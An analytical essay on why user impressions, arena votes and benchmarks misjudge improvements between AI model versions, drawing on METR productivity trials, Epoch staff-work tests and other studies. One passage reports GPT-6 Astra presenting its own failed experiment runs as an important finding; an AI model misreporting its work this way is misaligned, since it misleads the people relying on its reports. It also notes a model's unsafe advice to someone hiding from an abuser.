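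When Ruthenis first used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes reports, its summaries seemed dense and intelligent. Most of them later turned out to be weak in substance, and the good impression faded. Good style may therefore influence first impressions more than later ones.

The Sonnet example is less convincing. Anthropic reported that the updated version scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 33.4%, so programmers had reasons to like it besides its personality. Ruthenis's wider forecast, that new models would bring only subtle improvements, has not held either. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, Epoch AI lists 0% for Llama 4 Maverick and 96% for the best model to date. But the warning about personality doesn't depend on that forecast.

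The opposing view is that a model's manner is part of its usefulness. Someone who asks for help with a vague idea needs a model that works out what they mean, takes the next step without being told, or asks when it can't tell. The programmer who preferred older Claude models to Opus 5 because the older models asked questions had noticed a difference in usefulness that benchmarks rarely record. LMSYS built style control, but it also treats style as a real part of what people prefer.

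Style can make an answer more useful, as when a clear layout helps a reader find the important condition in a contract. But users may vote the same way for an answer made worse by a confident tone that stops them from checking a wrong clause. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for being too agreeable is a warning, because users can easily mistake agreement for understanding.

### Separating style from correctness

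A blind comparison of the original answers measures people's overall preference, including the effect of style. To measure how much of that preference comes from style, a tester can have a third model rewrite both answers to the same length, tone and format, and then ask new judges to compare the rewritten versions. Someone must check that the rewriting has not corrected errors or added new ones. GPT-4, for example, often changed the meaning of image prompts when it rewrote them.

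Correctness needs its own score, preferably from tests or from experts who look up the facts. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, human and AI judges compared deliberately flawed answers and rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji recommend scoring accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made AI judges better at assessing accuracy but did not significantly improve the ratings of ordinary human judges, so adding an accuracy question to a survey may not be enough. Relying on an AI judge's overall preference is also risky, because *Style Outweighs Substance* found that such preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of a model's behaviour.

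Suppose a law firm tries both versions on 200 questions. The new version wins 62% of the blind comparisons, but only 51% after the answers are rewritten in the same style. Experts find 83% of its answers correct, compared with 82% for the old version. The improvement is then mostly in the writing, which may still justify the upgrade if the answers are easier to use. If the new version instead won 62% of the comparisons but its accuracy was 75%, compared with 82% for the old version, the firm should keep the old version even if its staff prefer the new one.

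Rewriting single answers can't test initiative or the ability to read a user's intentions. To test those, the firm needs to set tasks that leave out a detail and record whether the model asked about it, guessed correctly or acted on a wrong assumption. Arena moved in this direction in June 2026, when it launched a leaderboard for longer tasks. The leaderboard counts events such as file downloads, retries and users' objections instead of relying on votes alone.

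## Which tasks exaggerate an improvement and which hide it

Two people who judge answers equally well can disagree about a new version because they give it different work. An upgrade changes nothing on tasks that the old model always completed or that the new model still always fails. The visible improvement comes from the tasks in between, which make up much more of some people's work than others'.

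### Tasks the old model already did

Suppose the old model always completes 90% of an office worker's requests and succeeds at 30% of the remaining, harder ones. The new version succeeds at 60% of the harder ones. The worker's overall success rate rises from 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 93% to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 96%, an improvement the worker is unlikely to notice. A benchmark made up only of the harder requests would show a rise from 30% to 60%. By Miller's formula for sample sizes, detecting a rise from 93% to 96% takes about 900 requests on each version, while detecting a rise from 30% to 60% takes about 40.

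Reactions to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 fit this pattern. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post by thezvi, collected dozens of them. Dan Shipper and Katie Parrott, who test AI tools for the media company Every, found that the most adept users thought the model transformed their hardest tasks, while less advanced users struggled to find a use for it. Mike Konczal saw no notable improvement for people like him who build small apps as a hobby, but said the model was adding to his technical work in economics.

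Habit can hide a gain too. People learn what a model can't do and stop asking for it, so after an upgrade they keep sending requests the old version could handle. Anthropic advised Fable 5 users to start with tasks harder than they thought earlier versions could manage. One programmer realised he had been keeping tasks narrow to suit older models, and that Fable 5 did better with larger ones.

Some users keep a list of requests that earlier models failed and try them on each new release. This exaggerates the improvement, because the old model might also have solved some of them on a second attempt. If it has a 30% chance of solving each request, it will solve about 30% of its past failures when asked again. To correct for this, users can rerun the old model on the list too and count only the difference between the two results as improvement.

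### Long chains of steps

A small gain in reliability can make a large difference to a job with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single mistake ruins the job, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The table compares a model that gets 98% of steps right with one that gets 99% right.

| Steps in the job | 98% per step | 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% |
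| 500 | 0.004% | 0.7% |

An increase in per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% is hard to notice in a 5-step task but seems large in a 50-step task. In a 500-step task it is hard to notice again, because both versions nearly always fail. The longest task the model completes at least half the time grows from 34 steps to 68, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of work a user can hand over.

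A new version can also become more reliable by catching its own mistakes. A model that gets 2% of steps wrong but repairs half of those errors in time does as well as one that gets 1% wrong and repairs none. A benchmark of single, short questions might show little of this gain. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, described Fable 5 as the first model he had used that took measurements, added logs and checked that a bug was gone before it reported success. He has an interest in praising the model, but the behaviour he describes would matter most on long jobs.

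Chains of steps may help explain why programmers saw Claude Opus 4.5 as a leap when its index score did not show one. Cherny recalled that within a few weeks of its release he had stopped using his code editor, because he was giving all his programming to the model through a text window. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called Fable 5 a step change of about the same size as Opus 4.5, greatest in long sessions on very difficult problems.

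The programmer Taelin, who gave the most detailed account of Fable 5, had asked several models to speed up an experimental program for evaluating code. Opus 4.8 worked for eight hours and made most tests 6% to 34% faster. In two hours, Fable 5 made one test 1,770% faster and at least doubled the speed of four others. It also found a subtle bug in Taelin's code. Taelin called this a "personal singularity moment". However, Fable 5's average gain was 22%, within the range Opus 4.8 had reached on most tests, and Taelin had not yet confirmed that the changes were correct.

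None of these users measured how often a single step failed, so the arithmetic is only a plausible explanation of their reactions. Others who gave Fable 5 hard work were less impressed. Matt Parlmer, for example, used it for a working day on difficult software problems and judged it an incremental improvement that was harder to steer.

### Getting it right every time

The calculation above assumes that the model's mistakes at each step are random and independent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The Google team wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four slight variations on one task.

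Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the researchers estimated the chance of four right answers in a row as:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from the c right ones, and C(6, 4) is 15. A model that answers correctly five times out of six has an ordinary score of 83% but a consistency score of 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the consistency scores for the four questions in a family gives the estimated chance of getting all 16 answers right.

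The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 tries at a question to be correct. If errors were independent, a model with a 97% success rate would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because a model fails repeatedly on a few questions and almost never on the others. A long job that avoids a model's weak spots may therefore succeed far more often than it would if errors were independent, while one that hits a weak spot may fail every time. If an upgrade removes a weak spot, users whose work was affected by it can see a large improvement even though the average score barely changes.

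The stricter measure also separates models that score about the same on the usual one. The top five are within about two points of each other on a single try, but their consistency scores range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Someone who automates a routine task and doesn't check each result would care much more about the difference in consistency.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong during development, so these numbers don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. That selection would have been unfair to the models they used for it, but 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after they had finished collecting questions. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the basic questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. The researchers did not ask them to repeat the test.

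### Tasks with an automatic check

A computer can grade code by running tests, but code that passes can still be unfit to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed. None was ready for the project to accept as it stood.

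All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one, about a third of the 1.3 hours the tasks had originally taken. The agent had therefore done useful work, but much less than one would assume from a pass. The sample is very small, and both projects have unusually high standards.

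In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written repairs for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted. They did not know which repairs were written by AI. They approved only 68% of the human repairs, and METR treated that rate as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its repairs approved would score 50%.

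Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was about 24 points below the benchmark score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. The models may be capable of better work, because they had only one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. METR also thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems.

This gap distorts a comparison between two versions only if its size differs between them. METR found that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. When METR included only models that led the benchmark at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

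Test scores can exaggerate or hide an improvement, as two upgrades show. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, repairs that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the maintainers approved hardly any more of them. Many repairs that would previously have failed now worked but were badly written. Between Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number that passed rose only from 60 to 63, and most of the improvement was in the quality of the code. A maintainer would have found the first upgrade disappointing compared with its test score and the second better than its score suggested. With so few repairs per model, these differences are suggestive at best.

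Programmers' impressions of a model depend on how closely they read the code it writes. Someone who reads every line will notice bad style that a benchmark doesn't measure, but a programmer who only checks that the program runs is applying much the same standard as the benchmark and will miss the bad style.

### Work that must be complete to be useful

An employer may need an entire report to be right before anyone can use it. Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do, such as planning research and designing charts, using the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

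In November, Epoch tested six newer or competing models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. If this round is comparable to the earlier one, Fable gained 17 points in about a month and Astra gained nothing. But a manager who wanted finished work would have seen no difference between the two models, because someone still had to check and correct everything.

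Suppose a task has 20 independent requirements and the result is usable only if it meets them all. A model that meets 65% of requirements almost never succeeds, and one that meets 82% succeeds about 2% of the time. At 97%, the success rate is 54%. A user who counts only finished tasks would therefore miss most of the progress, and the last part would seem sudden.

Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from Epoch's test, and Epoch now partly automates the work. Removing it makes sense for a test of what AI can't yet do, but it also keeps the average score down and leaves out the improvement that was most useful to the staff.

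The tie on the index probably hides differences between fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) splits the index by subject for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. Epoch's tests of its own work may contain more of the tasks Claude models do well.

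A different selection of professional work produced a different winner. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields where it expects advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law and trading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering, and judged Fable 5.2 clever but expensive. A company choosing between the two models would do better to build a similar benchmark from its own staff's tasks than to trust either ranking.

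### Quality that the user cannot judge

Users can notice that answers have become more accurate only if they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao gave a hard problem to o1, GPT-4's successor, and compared it to a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student. He thought earlier models were closer to an incompetent one. Most people could not have followed either model's proof, so they could not have seen this improvement.

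The opposite error is to accept work that only looks expert. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues recognised the mistake because they run such experiments themselves. A reader without that experience might have taken the supposed finding as evidence that the new version could do research.

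Such errors become harder to find as models improve. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thought that the model's remaining weaknesses were harder to describe because they were no longer mainly simple mistakes or fabrications. The failures on Google's test suggest that simple mistakes still happen, at least with pictures. But in a long written report, an expert may now need to look for a poor choice of method instead of a false statement.

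Non-experts struggle to assess advice on digital safety, for example. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) used 450 questions from Reddit about problems such as hacked accounts, scams and stalking. Experts listed what a good answer to each question should and should not contain, and an AI judge graded answers against these lists. One question involved copying a file into an encrypted vault and then securely deleting it. Answers explained the vault well but did not warn that the original copy would remain on the disk, so a user who followed them would have wrongly felt safer.

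A model's presentation can improve while its content gets slightly worse, as happened between two versions of GPT-5. GPT 5.3 included 82% of the facts that the experts wanted, down from 85% for GPT 5.0, but its score on desirable features of delivery, such as putting the most important information first, rose from 82% to 92%. A worried user would probably notice the clearer answer but not the missing fact. On other tasks, a less skilled user may gain more than they realise. One reader of thezvi's post argued that weak programmers benefit from a better model because it avoids subtle bugs they would never have spotted.

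### Areas that did not improve

A model can improve a lot overall without getting better at everything. Meiklejohn and colleagues tested 18 models, asking each question five times. Scores changed by −3 to +2 percentage points between versions of the same family and size, except for Qwen, whose score rose 16 points from version 3 to version 3.6 Plus.

Much of Qwen's gain seems to have come from better presentation. Presentation faults, such as giving far more information than the question needed, fell from 86% to 34% on the experts' criteria, while the share of wanted facts that Qwen included rose only from 83% to 88%. Grok 4.20 did worse than Grok 4 mainly because it included fewer of the wanted facts, 79% compared with 89%.

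The average score across all models was 82%, but 14% of answers scored below 65%. (The paper's abstract rounds this to one in ten.) One model advised someone hiding from an abuser to wear a disguise to a shop because, it said, abusers rarely go to shops at midday. A higher score on a general index is no reason to trust a new version more with a question like that. The study included no models newer than the generation of Claude Opus 4.6, so later versions may have improved.

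Progress in perceiving images has also been uneven. Perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers in the study by Kelly and colleagues, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. David Manheim, who keeps his own test of visual reasoning, found Fable 5 at most slightly better than Opus. It planned better and kept trying for longer, but still failed to perceive what the tasks required. Anthropic's figures for reading scientific diagrams are more encouraging, rising from 80.4% for Opus 4.8 to 88.9% for Mythos 5, which has the same trained network as Fable 5. These results suggest that gains vary too much between visual tasks for a buyer to rely on "vision" as a single category.

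Users tend to overestimate a model's progress in one subject when they trust it because of its work in another. A programmer whose new model suddenly writes excellent code may also trust its assessment of a suspicious email. A benchmark that tests models on suspicious emails would correct this mistake, but an overall index would reinforce it.

### Two opposite verdicts from early 2025

In March 2025, the founder of a company that used language models to find security flaws in software complained that recent progress had been mostly an illusion. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 had quickly raised scores on the company's internal benchmark. Two later Claude releases brought only small gains, and OpenAI's new reasoning models brought none, even as the models' public scores climbed. The founders of other AI start-ups had reported the same pattern.

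The company had measured its results and was not relying on impressions alone. The founder suspected that AI companies were partly cheating by training on test questions. A second explanation was that benchmarks resembled exams, with short, self-contained problems, whereas finding a flaw required understanding a codebase too large for the model to read at once. The founder also thought that developers had trained models to sound clever in conversation. The models kept listing theoretical flaws even when told to report only those an attacker could exploit in practice, which wasted the time of security staff who already had too many alerts.

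Replies to the post challenged parts of this account:

- The internal benchmark had already begun to saturate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it might have missed later gains.
- OpenAI's o1 worked badly as an agent without a harness designed for it. Another security specialist had seen the same disappointing results, but could not tell whether the reasoning models lacked ability or needed different prompts.
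- A search company's private questions ranked models in much the same order as public benchmarks did, which counts against cheating as the whole explanation. An employee of Google DeepMind said the company worked hard to keep test questions out of its training data, but also tuned its models towards well-known benchmarks and probably overfitted to some.
- Some people's work had changed a lot. A consultant reported that in about six months AI had gone from a minor aid to something that could automate around half of the firm's work.

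The founder later clarified that the newest Claude model was better than the last, only by less than expected.

Two months earlier, a journalist who covers AI had argued the reverse, that progress was as fast as ever but ordinary users could no longer see it. The top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year, and models were beating experts on graduate-level science questions. Few people ask such questions, and ordinary users judged AI by everyday failures, such as miscounting the letters in a word. Newspapers were reporting a slowdown the day after OpenAI announced o3. The journalist worried that politicians would be unprepared for abilities they had never seen for themselves.

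Part of the evidence for that argument has since been discredited. One study it relied on reported that AI helped scientists discover 44% more materials, but MIT, where the author had worked, later said the paper should be withdrawn from public discussion. METR's reviews also suggest that a 72% score on SWE-bench Verified corresponded to considerably less usable code than it appeared to. But the main point still holds for anyone whose requests the old model could already handle.

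It can't explain the security company's experience, since that work was very hard. A better explanation is that errors compound over long chains of steps. By METR's estimate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, and a thorough search of a large codebase takes much longer. Models could have improved considerably and still have failed at nearly all of this work, just as models that get 98% and 99% of steps right both almost always fail at a 500-step task.

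Later events support this reading. *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* (Linford, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra was the first model to find flaws in real software and combine them into working attacks by itself. OpenAI gave the full capability only to selected partners. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of such attacks, so that benchmark is now saturated. The founder's description of security work was therefore out of date within eighteen months. The complaint about false alarms may have lasted longer, because a program can confirm that an attack works but cannot determine which of a company's thousands of weaknesses its staff should fix first.

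### The direction of the error

The table shows how each kind of task misleads someone who wants to know how much a new version has improved overall.

| Kind of task | Impressions | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The old model already did it | Hide the gain | Hide it on easy tests; on difficult tests, show a gain that this user won't see |
| The user saved it because the old model failed | Exaggerate the gain, unless the old model gets another try | Exaggerate it if the makers chose questions that the old version had failed |
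| A long chain that the new version can now finish | Exaggerate the gain, though the leap on these jobs is real | Hide it if the test has only short tasks |
| A chain still too long for both versions | Hide the gain | Hide it if only a finished job counts |
| A computer can check the result | Fairly accurate if the user reviews the work; otherwise the same error as the benchmark | Usually exaggerate usable work, but can hide better quality |
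| The work must be complete to be useful | Hide the gain until the last requirements are met, then exaggerate it | Partial credit shows progress but exaggerates usable work |
| The user cannot judge the quality | Hide greater accuracy and exaggerate better presentation | Fairly accurate if experts set the criteria; otherwise the same error as the user |
| The area did not improve | Exaggerate progress if users trust the model's general reputation | An overall index exaggerates it; a test of that area does not |

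## Measuring the effect of AI on working time

To learn whether AI helps people finish their work sooner, researchers have to time them at work, because votes and benchmark scores don't measure this. Nobody can observe how long the same person would have taken on the same task without AI, so researchers also need a comparison, which a randomised trial provides.

### METR's first trial

The best-known trial of this kind ran from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. They had worked on their project for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated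 coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, programmers could choose any tool, or none if they expected it not to help. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for.

Participants completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), although almost everyone had expected them to take less time.

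| Source of the estimate | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecasting the result | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, forecasting the result | −38% |
| The programmers, before each task | −24% |
| The programmers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

By these figures, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the programmers believed it had taken about 80.

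The 19% comes from a regression, because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder and a plain comparison of average times would have given 34%. The regression is:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 if not, F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the leftover variation. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The forecast adjusts for the task's difficulty, and it can't bias the result because the programmers made it before the coin toss.

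The programmers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI caused no slowdown on the tasks with the largest predicted savings. The programmers could tell which tasks suited AI better but overestimated how much it would help. Similarly, Arena's voters were more consistent in judging which answer was better than in judging whether an answer was good enough.

### Why AI may have slowed them down

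Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including overconfidence. The programmers could always work without AI, so those who recognised that it was slowing them down would have stopped using it.

Three other explanations concern the projects. The programmers already knew the code so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects also averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and programmers reported that AI made stray changes in large files. Finally, much of what a contributor needs to know was not written down, and one programmer compared the AI to someone new to the project.

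The last explanation is that the AI was unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes it generated in Cursor, and over half said they often had to make major corrections. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's work and doing nothing visible. One participant later wrote that, at least outside the study, they often opened social media while a prompt ran and stayed there long after it finished.

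It is less clear why the work felt faster. Some programmers said that it took less effort with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. People may judge their speed partly by how tired they feel, though another participant noticed no difference in effort.

### Objections to the first trial

METR paid $150 an hour for all tasks, with or without AI. Some critics thought this rewarded slow work, but it could explain the result only if it slowed people down more when they had AI. The recordings also rule out large errors in the reported times. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the programmers' own reports.

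A better objection is that many of the programmers were new to the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before. The one programmer then known to have more than 50 hours' experience with it seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second programmer told METR that they had had over 100 hours of experience before the study. That person had been slower with AI, and including their tasks brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero, though two people are too few to settle the matter.

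The sample is small. The original interval for the slowdown starts at only 2%, and an analysis that also allows for chance in which programmers took part gives a somewhat wider interval, which may include no slowdown. One participant also admitted withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Becker and colleagues have stronger evidence of a gap between felt and measured speed than of a slowdown. Even if AI increased working time by only 2%, the programmers' belief that it had saved them 20% was wrong by 22 percentage points. Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slows down most programmers, and they expected later tools to do better.

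### The late-2025 follow-up

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which METR began in August 2025. It had 57 programmers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial, and covered 143 projects and over 800 tasks. Many programmers now used agents such as Claude Code, which can work through a whole task by themselves.

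METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning programmers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR described the first result as "a speedup of -18%", which at least one online summary misread as an 18% slowdown. Other posts claimed that the study had found an 18% boost in productivity. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, objects that METR considered the data too unreliable to support that claim. Both intervals also include zero.

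METR's main concern is that some programmers and tasks were missing from the trial. More programmers than before refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost many of those who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to issues that would take 20 hours without it. Suppose all of a programmer's tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time on 40% of them but saves nothing on the rest. The true saving is 20%, but the trial will find no saving if the programmer submits only the tasks that AI does not speed up.

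Agents also made time harder to measure. A programmer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. If the two tasks overlap for an hour, the programmer could record an hour for each or half an hour for each.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. One programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others said that AI changed the quality of their work or the kinds of task they chose. Such changes can add value that task times don't measure. METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

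### Differences between tasks and programmers

A pseudonymous blogger reanalysed METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The programmer who gained the most saved an estimated 25%.

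These differences support METR's explanation, because withholding the most suitable tasks would then lower the average gain. To see by how much, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that the missing ones had gains near the top of the observed range. This gave a saving of about 20%. The figure illustrates how large the effect of selection could be, but it isn't an estimate of the true effect of AI, because the data don't cover the missing tasks. TFD also chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, and gave no margins of error.

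### Why these trials do not measure an upgrade

Both trials compare AI with no AI, but a team that already uses AI wants to know whether it would work faster with the new version than with the old one. Comparing the two trials gives only a rough answer. With AI, tasks took 1.19 times as long as without it in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long for returning programmers in the second. Dividing 0.82 by 1.19 suggests that people needed 31% less time with the AI of late 2025 than with that of early 2025. If the two estimates are independent, the margin of error for that reduction runs from about 5% to 50%.

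But the models weren't all that changed. The programmers had several more months of practice and better harnesses. They submitted different tasks for a third of the pay, and only 10 of the original 16 came back. Some may also have become slower without AI because they were out of practice, which would make the AI look better even if it had not improved. So the comparison can't show how much of the 31%, if any, came from newer models.

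### Do better models save more time?

A few experiments have randomly assigned people to different models. The earliest large one, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to no AI. They translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each text took about ten minutes without AI. Three experienced translators graded every translation, and high grades earned a bonus. Each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, cut the translators' time by 12.3% and raised their grades by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale.

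Translators who had been slow on a first task without AI saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase, while the fast ones saved 4.9%.

Merali (2025) repeated the experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again using 13 models. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising reports and analysing test results. Each year of progress in the models cut the time taken by about 8%. On tasks that required several steps with other software, the reduction was 4.8%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. But participants had only a basic chatbot, without the tools that agents now use. The 8% may overstate the effect of newer models. Merali treated the group without AI as if it had a model from November 2022, so part of the trend may come from having any AI at all.

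On the analytical and writing tasks, participants' grades averaged about 4.35 out of 7 whichever model they used. When the models did the same tasks alone, stronger ones earned better grades, and the best averaged over 6. Participants improved the weaker models' work but made the best models' work worse. A grade of 5 was enough to double a participant's pay, so many would have earned more by handing in a strong model's answer unchanged.

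Merali concludes that people can improve only drafts that are slightly better than their own work, and that they make much better drafts worse, bringing them closer to their own level. Participants may also have described the task to the model less fully than the researchers did when testing it alone. In either case, the stronger models would have scored much higher on a benchmark without improving the finished work. The translators' grades did rise with better models, so this doesn't happen in every job.

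### Benchmark scores, preferences and time

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared all three kinds of evidence in one experiment. The researchers gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. Some had no AI, and the rest had one of seven models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

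Users tended to finish tasks faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but the time saved was not proportional to the gain in score. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than the chat version of the smaller CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, and that difference could be due to chance. People with GPT-4o were not measurably faster than those with GPT-3.5, but the researchers added GPT-4o later, so participants were not randomly assigned to it.

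Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, higher scores may stop bringing practical benefits. That is possible, but each model had only about 25 to 35 users, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain. Simple tasks also leave a stronger model little room to help.

Users' preferences can be a poor guide to how much a model speeds up their work. People worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, yet they rated it less helpful, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 4.2. They accepted 5% of its code completions, compared with 9% for the smaller model, although that difference could be due to chance. Some complained that its completions ignored the rest of their code. In chat it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other models.

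METR's first trial left open whether people's misjudgement of AI affects how they compare a new version with the old one. If users overestimated both versions by the same amount, they could still tell which one made them work faster. Mozannar and colleagues found a case where users could not tell, because of things people notice at once, such as a slow reply.

### Random assignment in everyday use

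*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which tested changes of model version on people's own projects. It used OpenHands, an open-source programming agent with a public website. The site randomly assigned a model to each new conversation and asked users to rate the agent's work from one to five stars.

User satisfaction was 5.9% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a separate test, it was 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks the researchers examined. Users' behaviour gives some support to their ratings, since they sent 32% fewer messages and uploaded code to their project 16% less often in sessions with GPT-5.

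Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, so the researchers trained a small model to predict the missing ones from signs such as the tone of a user's messages. They then used the real ratings to correct for errors in the predictions. This narrowed the interval for the difference between the two Claude versions from between −4.0% and 11.8% to between 2.0% and 8.1%, which excludes zero. The improvement is surprisingly large, because the predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, which by the usual formula should narrow an interval by about 4%. Unless the predictions were far better for these sessions, the wider interval is safer. It includes zero, so it is unclear whether users preferred the newer Claude.

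The study measured satisfaction, so it can't show whether anyone worked faster. But it shows that a company can assign versions at random without asking anyone to give up AI.

METR tried out a redesigned experiment in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published on 30 November. It randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

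This is the most direct evidence so far that a newer model can save people a lot of time. But it comes from a single task whose result a computer can measure, so a model can try many ideas and keep the fastest. The comparison also leaves out Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so we can learn little from it about the gain from one version to the next.

### How to test one version against another

A team can adapt METR's original design by comparing the new version with the old one instead of with no AI. Programmers list their tasks in advance and forecast how long each will take, and the team then randomly assigns one of the two versions to each task. Nobody has to work without AI, so people have much less reason to refuse to take part or to withhold tasks. Some may still hold back their hardest work if they are convinced one version is better, so it helps if they don't know which version they have, either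 before or during a task.

Both versions must run during the same weeks. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026), a study of an AI design tool, shows why. The platform switched to a newer model halfway through the study, and the share of tasks finished within a minute then rose from 47% to 53%. The researchers did not attribute the rise to the new model, because the number of users and the time of year had changed too. A team that compares March on the old version with April on the new one has the same problem.

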